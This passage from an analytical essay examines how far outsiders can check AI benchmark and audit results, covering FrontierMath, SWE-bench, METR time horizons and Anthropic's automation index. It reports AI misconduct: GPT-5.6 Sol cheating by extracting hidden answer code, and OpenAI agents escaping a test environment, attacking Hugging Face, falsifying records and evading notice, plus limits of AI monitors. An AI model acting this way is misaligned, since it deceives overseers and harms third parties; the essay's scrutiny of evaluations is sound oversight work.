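$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{237} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{53}} \approx 0.075,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The result is compatible with no inflation at all, and also with 20 points of it.

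On Tier 4 the gap was reversed, with the model scoring 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the rest. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 18% and 50%, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* treats as "no evidence of over-fitting". But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some inflation in the scores on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch could check by splitting the scores of other companies' models the same way. If only OpenAI's models did unusually well on the problems OpenAI had, access would be the likely reason.

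Ownership also lets OpenAI run the test itself. It reported a score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch's own test found 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computation, or a different set of problems (180 rather than 290). Glazer later confirmed that the higher-scoring run used far more reasoning than the public version allowed. He knew this from the model's reasoning traces, which outsiders did not have.

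### The corrections to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. It repeated that figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* and promised to fix mistakes as they turned up. In January 2026, tests of GPT-5.2 Pro exposed two faulty Tier 4 problems. Epoch could re-grade old answers to the one with a faulty grader, but it had to run the stronger models again on the one with faulty wording.

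On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. On 12 June, Epoch released version 2, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. These 147 problems make up 42% of the original 350, six times the original estimate.

Epoch deserves credit for publishing an awkward number about its own work. But the same people ran the test and found the errors in its private problems, and the changelog gives the number of problems affected without describing the mistakes. Outsiders can't check the private corrections or estimate how many errors remain.

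Outsiders could check FrontierMath's public sample problems, but few seem to have done so. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a nonsensical formula in the first sample problem, which took five minutes to spot but had been online for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed about the formula, but thought that models had basically understood what he meant. Epoch later corrected the wording of another public problem, after several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as originally worded.

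A thorough check of a dozen problems could have shown that the 7% estimate was too low. A random sample of twelve has about an 81% chance of containing at least four faulty problems if 42% of all problems are faulty, but less than a 1% chance if only 7% are. This works only if the sample is random, and Epoch does not claim that its public problems were chosen at random.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models in a similar order. A simple calculation shows why both could happen. If a model solves a share $c$ of the sound problems and gets no credit on the faulty share $f$, its score is

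$$c(1-f).$$

With $f$ at 42%, a model that would score 87% on an error-free test would score only 50%. Every other model's score would shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same. The real effect was probably smaller, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 of FrontierMath with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on version 1. Part of the increase comes from a better model and part from a better answer key, and separating the two requires testing the same model on both versions.

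### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tasks come from real repairs to open-source software. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The fix must then pass tests that researchers can read but the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

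By February 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, so it selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

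In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

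OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have the opposite fault, a test so lax that it passes a bad repair, because models would appear to solve such tasks and the audit would not have selected them. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already close to that.

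Some models had already learned details missing from the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. Contamination can therefore hide a faulty test, because a model that has learned the missing detail will pass and the task will look sound.

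OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

Hiding SWE-bench Verified would not have prevented this contamination, since the repairs were already public when researchers turned them into a test. FrontierMath's unpublished problems are better protected, though not completely. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work.

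### SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. It retracted the recommendation in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that reviewed the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.

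AI agents then investigated each of the 286 tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken falls between the two results.

The reviewers examined only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. The engineers may also have been more inclined to find faults because they knew every task was under suspicion. OpenAI could have tested for both problems by including some unflagged tasks. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, lax tests were the fault the engineers cited most often, so the benchmark's faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

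| Test | How reviewers chose the problems | Faulty problems | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, version 1 | Review of the whole benchmark | 147 of 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | About 82 of 138 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Automated filter, then review of 286 flagged tasks | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |

Readers can't use even the last column to rank the three tests by quality, because Epoch counted every problem it corrected or removed, while OpenAI's reviewers judged how badly a flaw affected a task. A wrong digit in an answer key is also easier to classify as an error than a vague description of a software fault.

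### Whether secrecy made errors last longer

The dates provide little evidence that secrecy delayed the discovery of FrontierMath's errors. Its original problems had been in use for about 19 months when Epoch released the corrected version, and SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. These dates mark only the large audits, and people may have noticed individual faults much earlier. Advanced mathematics is also harder to check than most code, so FrontierMath's errors might have lasted just as long if the problems had been public.

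Better AI models may explain the timing of the three audits more than openness does. All three appeared within about five months, and two used AI to search for faults. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect tasks more deeply than was previously affordable or practical. If so, owners of hidden tests who look for errors can also find them faster than before.

Secrecy affected who could look for errors. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it did not create, using the public tasks, and anyone who doubts the result can read the same tasks and tests. An independent mathematician would need OpenAI's permission and Epoch's help to check FrontierMath's private problems in the same way. OpenAI can see most of the official solutions, so it may be able to tell when its model is right and the answer key is wrong. Its competitors cannot check whether errors in the answer key lowered their scores.

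Test owners can reduce this drawback without publishing everything at the start. In a reply to the post about interpreting FrontierMath scores, a member of Epoch's team wondered whether the privacy was worth the trouble and suggested releasing about 30 new problems a month, each set kept secret only until models had been tested on it. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, wants benchmarks to work like open-source software, where anyone can report a bug or submit a fix. Updates would be small and numbered, so models would need to repeat only the tasks that changed.

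Epoch has changed its approach in two newer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* offers paid access to the programs that check solutions to a set of unsolved problems, with a commitment to give no organisation exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 public problems with no known solutions as of August 2026, so a model had none to memorise. As solutions appear, Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. This requires knowing the real cutoff date, which outsiders usually have to take from the developer.

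## METR's time horizons: a published formula and the scoring choices behind it

METR, a non-profit research organisation, keeps most of its test tasks private, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. But it publishes the outcomes of individual runs and the code that turns them into a score, so outsiders can redo much of the scoring without seeing the tasks.

The time horizon score expresses a model's ability as the length of the software tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since added new models to a chart that shows horizons growing exponentially. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped prompt calls for slower AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

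### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and times them. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

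METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\beta}$. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

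Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 300 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time satisfies

$$0.6\,(\log_2 300 - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The task must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than 300 minutes, or about a fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 60 minutes.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. In a March research note, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is correct for a slope defined with natural logarithms. Putting a slope of 0.6 per doubling into that formula would give 30 minutes instead of the correct 60. Outsiders can check METR's code to see which logarithm a slope uses, an option that users of AILuminate's grader don't have.

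### What outsiders can recompute

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the chart, links to the analysis code and the raw data. The data cover all 228 tasks in the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, including the private tasks. For each attempt, an outsider can see the model, the task, whether the model passed, and the human completion time METR assigned to the task.

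This is enough to recompute the horizons on the chart and their doubling time. An outsider can also drop some tasks, change the task weights or fit a different curve. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for 26 models without needing anything private from METR.

METR publishes the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks. To guard against contamination, it asks people not to train models on those 34, and it tests openly available models on the private tasks only through hosting companies that keep no data.

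Outsiders can't tell whether a private task is clear or whether its scoring program accepts a correct solution, and they have some reason to worry. When METR (2026) expanded the test in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, so nearly a third were affected. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring programs. Epoch corrected or removed a similar share of FrontierMath's problems. Outsiders could not have found most of the faults in either test.

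METR added 73 tasks in the same update. The formula had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new task set and to random variation between runs.

A developer could have trained on the published tasks. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.

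Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind, so METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move the result. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can repeat only the calculation and have to take Anthropic's word about the training.

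Outsiders also depend on METR to decide which models appear. METR says it may skip releases, and that it publishes a public model's horizon once it has an estimate it "can stand behind". This is a sensible policy for a small organisation, but it means the data don't show every evaluation METR has started.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by making the fitted curves too flat. The code was supposed to find the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed passes and failures most likely. Instead, it maximised a quantity of the form

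$$10 \times (\text{weighted log-likelihood}) - \beta^2.$$

The last term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a curve from fitting random noise. Here it made every curve slightly shallower than the data justified.

A shallower curve raises a strong model's horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose those tasks establish that a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at about 300 minutes. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at about 345 minutes. Removing the penalty would cut the horizon by about 14%. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than its horizon, so the same flattening tends to lower the horizon.

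METR found that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Readers could not have noticed the mistake from the published formula, which did not change. Like the undocumented function in New York's DNA software, the mistake was in the implementation of the theory, but METR disclosed and explained it without a court order.

METR then looked for other choices that might matter as much and found, oddly, that failing a few easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

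METR tried several other curves that handle such failures differently. These curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A simpler version that gives every model the same slope was among the best at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on that simpler version. The logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, but they found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were roughly equally hard for AI models. A model that advanced from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that advanced from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both moves look the same size on METR's chart. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the simpler version on all twelve measures they used. The horizon estimates changed most for older models with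 horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

The two statisticians had to assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. Outsiders can use the release to improve the curve, but they can do much less about either assumption.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. In January 2026 the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. The previous version had 14 tasks of that length, 6 of them with measured times.

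METR's March note estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that about 80% of estimated times are within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks seem longer than they are. A six-hour task estimated at 20 hours is counted among the longest tasks, and a model that passes it gets credit for 20 hours of work. A 20-hour task estimated at six hours drops out of that group.

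METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%. It warns that the estimate is very uncertain because the method has to extrapolate from what happens when researchers add more noise to the data.

An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the other direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. A failed attempt is ambiguous evidence, since people may give up for reasons unrelated to a task's length, but leaving out every failure probably makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

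ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That makes sense, because if METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate could change if the errors in human times differed between short and long tasks, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

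The growth rate is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 under the old task set, but every 131 days under the January set. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR's researchers do not claim much precision for individual horizons. In January, one of the original paper's main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstate that precision. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, and points out that the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

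Critics had noticed the shortage of long tasks earlier, using METR's own data. *How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell, and credited METR with publishing the data that showed this. In reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

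### What a horizon says about real work

Other critics accept the numbers but object to the conclusions people draw from them. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that success half the time is a low bar, and that even the best model of May 2026 had plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%. METR also publishes 80% horizons. It says measuring 99% horizons would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

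In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about realism. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, while most jobs have neither, and it found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also says that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and that somebody who already knew the project would be quicker.

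Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It concludes that extrapolations from the chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. These data are better evidence about real work than any automatically scored test, but they come from the companies themselves, so they are even harder for outsiders to check than METR's.

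METR has responded by changing the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

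Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they make the score harder to check. An outsider can rerun a program that counts passes, but would have to read the proposed evaluations to judge whether METR's staff graded them too strictly.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to score cheating

A result had already depended on human judgement in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

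METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. It also reported the results of discarding those attempts or counting them as successes.

A simplified example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, and in ten attempts at 16-hour tasks it passes honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. The table gives the horizon of a logistic curve through those two points, next to METR's results.

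| Treatment of cheating | Example: pass rate at 16 hours | Example: 50% horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50% horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 57% | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 70% | 91 hours | Over 270 hours | None reported |

In the example, three attempts change the horizon ninefold. The curve crosses 50% within the range of the data if the model passes less than half of the 16-hour tasks, but if it passes more than half, the crossing lies beyond the longest tasks and its position depends entirely on how steeply the curve falls within that range. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours in March, so a horizon of 270 hours is a long extrapolation. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated does not avoid the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of its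 most informative long tasks.

Scoring cheating as failure measures what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved without cheating, but probably understates what it could have done, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on properly. Scoring cheating as success gives credit for finding a loophole, which takes some skill but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, rather than on the time horizon that outsiders had come to look for.

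OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval without breaking its own rules or reporting an inaccurate number. Readers would have learned from the interval that the horizon might be anywhere between 5 and 40 hours, but not that a different scoring rule would raise the estimate above 270 hours. By reporting all three results, METR let readers see that the test could no longer measure this model well. For older models, the released run data let outsiders find problems with the curve and the human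 times and calculate how much those problems mattered.

Neither kind of disclosure lets outsiders check which attempts were cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide the score. To check a decision, an outsider would need to read what the model did and what the task allowed, but METR publishes the instructions for only about one task in seven. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may be partly due to instructions that outsiders can't read.

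METR could have another auditor check its cheating labels without publishing the tasks. The auditor would label a random sample of runs without seeing METR's labels, and METR would publish how often the two agreed. The sample would have to include runs METR had not flagged, because undetected cheating is scored as success.

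## Evidence held by the developer: the Hugging Face investigation and Anthropic's automation index

METR could release its time-horizon results because it ran the tests itself. When an auditor investigates what happened inside a developer, the developer holds the records and decides which ones the auditor may publish. Readers may therefore see very little of the evidence, even if the auditor describes its method in detail.

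In August 2026, METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, relying on evidence held by OpenAI. A month later, Anthropic published its own measurement of how much of its research its model Claude does, and readers similarly have to rely on evidence held by Anthropic.

### Six days at OpenAI

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis was 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day.

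According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't query the internal research model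 behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Under these terms, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's plans to prevent another one. They also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had been urging companies to allow that kind of inquiry into serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

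They also did not check OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which they had not seen before publication, so METR's account of the incident is not a confirmation of OpenAI's. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to validate its report's key findings.

OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

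METR responded to this by stating on the first page that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement is useful because readers could otherwise only guess whether a missing paragraph would have changed those conclusions, but it still depends on METR's judgement of what is important. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

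### Using models to read the transcripts

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Even at an average of one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a billion words in total, which would take a person more than seven years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

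The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched for patterns, often by directing many other agents, and picked out passages for people to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly.

METR openly reports the mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for records the attacking agents had falsified found 96 but missed several others, including one falsified by the agent that had started the message board.

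GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy's summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. A second opinion from the same model can therefore repeat or worsen a bias.

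Another reason for doubt was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

To deal with the unreliability, the investigators rewrote the agents' instructions, read samples of the underlying material, and merged two categories of message that the software couldn't tell apart. The transcripts did not date the agents' actions, so the investigators estimated the times and compared them with 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

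The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. For their first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, which would tend to leave out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a plain text search for use of the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is just large enough to support that, because if all 100 messages came from agents in the set, the rule of three would put the missing share below about 3%.

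However, this check covers only the copy of the board that OpenAI supplied. By the time OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the messages. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any way that matters, but can't rule it out.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) later measured how well models do this kind of reading, using transcripts that people had already labelled for METR. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task, but only about 80% of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities. Researchers had produced most of the hidden-ability cases by instructing a model to sabotage its work, so the rate for spontaneous cases could be different.

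Error rates like these make rare behaviour hard to find. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, a model that catches 80% of it will flag 80 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. People would have to read about seven flagged transcripts for every real case, and would miss the other 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models are useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every instance. In METR's investigation, "many agents discussed cheating" is therefore a safer kind of finding than "no agent falsified its records on a large scale".

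### What outsiders can check about the attack

| Finding | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Transcripts | Hugging Face reports cutting them off on that date |
| Many of the tasks OpenAI had set were impossible | Estimate of 30–40% by the makers of the test | The makers' published paper |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Transcripts and the copy of the board | METR's description of the data |
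| About 700 agents joined the attack | Analysis of the transcripts, with much of the reading done by AI | METR's description of the method |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked | The agents' reasoning | Up to thirty quoted passages, plus paraphrases |

The first two findings have support from organisations other than METR and OpenAI. The number of agents on the board is also fairly reliable, because it is close to the number of transcripts found by the text search, which involves little judgement. The figure of 700 depends on a judgement about what counts as taking part.

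The agents' motive requires the most interpretation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed instead to be after information about the scoring software. The investigators departed from the developer's first account, which is some evidence of their independence. But readers would need the transcripts to judge which account is right, because METR chose which passages to quote, and a few dozen can't represent more than a thousand long records.

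Another auditor could repeat the analysis with a model from a different company, which might expose errors specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would probably refuse to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but the auditor could run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's computers.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index is meant to show how close AI is to developing its own successors. The company announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

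The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

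*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then analyzed how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude assigned the automation levels.

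Sampling error is a minor problem with so many tasks. If Anthropic drew them at random and counted each one equally, the 95% margin of error around 26% would be only 0.7 percentage points. The rating of each task matters far more, because most of the work sits one level below the line. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the raters wrongly promote a share $m$ of the AL3 work. If the true AL4 share is $x$, then

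$$x + m(90 - x) = 26.$$

If the raters mislabel one AL3 task in ten as AL4, the true AL4 share is about 19%. If they mislabel one in five, it is 10%. If they are instead too strict and miss a fifth of AL4 work, the true share is 32.5%.

The February figure could help to narrow down how often the raters promoted AL3 work to AL4. If 40% of the work had been at AL3 in February and the raters had promoted a fifth of it, the reported AL4 share would have been at least 8%. Anthropic reported less than 1%, so with that AL3 share the raters could have promoted at most one AL3 task in forty. An outsider would need the actual February share at AL3 to make this calculation, and would have to assume that the raters promoted AL3 work at the same rate in both months.

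Anthropic drew the tasks from July's records, which also weakens the comparison between the two months. By July, its staff may have been doing many small jobs only because Claude made them easy. If Anthropic then applied the same list to February, it could have missed work that people were doing at the time and later dropped. The AL4 threshold can also exaggerate a change. If most tasks moved from just below it to just above it, the index would jump even though the daily work had changed only slightly.

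The share also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude leads 90 tasks that take an hour each and people lead ten that take 40 hours each, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's article give the 26% figure without explaining how the tasks are weighted.

When Claude rates Claude's work, it may recognise and favour work like its own, the problem Bansal and Maini found when they had language models judge their own trainees. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Neither Mint nor Raj mentions people checking the ratings. Anthropic staff could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers, and the company could publish this check without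 revealing its research, much as METR could with its cheating labels.

Anthropic published figures on the monitoring of its agents at the same time, and they are just as hard for outsiders to interpret. In August it had about 30,000 agents working at any moment on its main internal platform. Software checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. That rate could be low because the agents rarely try anything dangerous or because the software misses most of the dangerous actions, and outsiders can't tell which without the false-safe rate. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

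Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and, according to Raj, to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics. It would also like other developers to publish comparable figures. But if each company rates its own work with its own models, a difference between two companies' figures might come from the models doing the rating.

### What an auditor gains from more access

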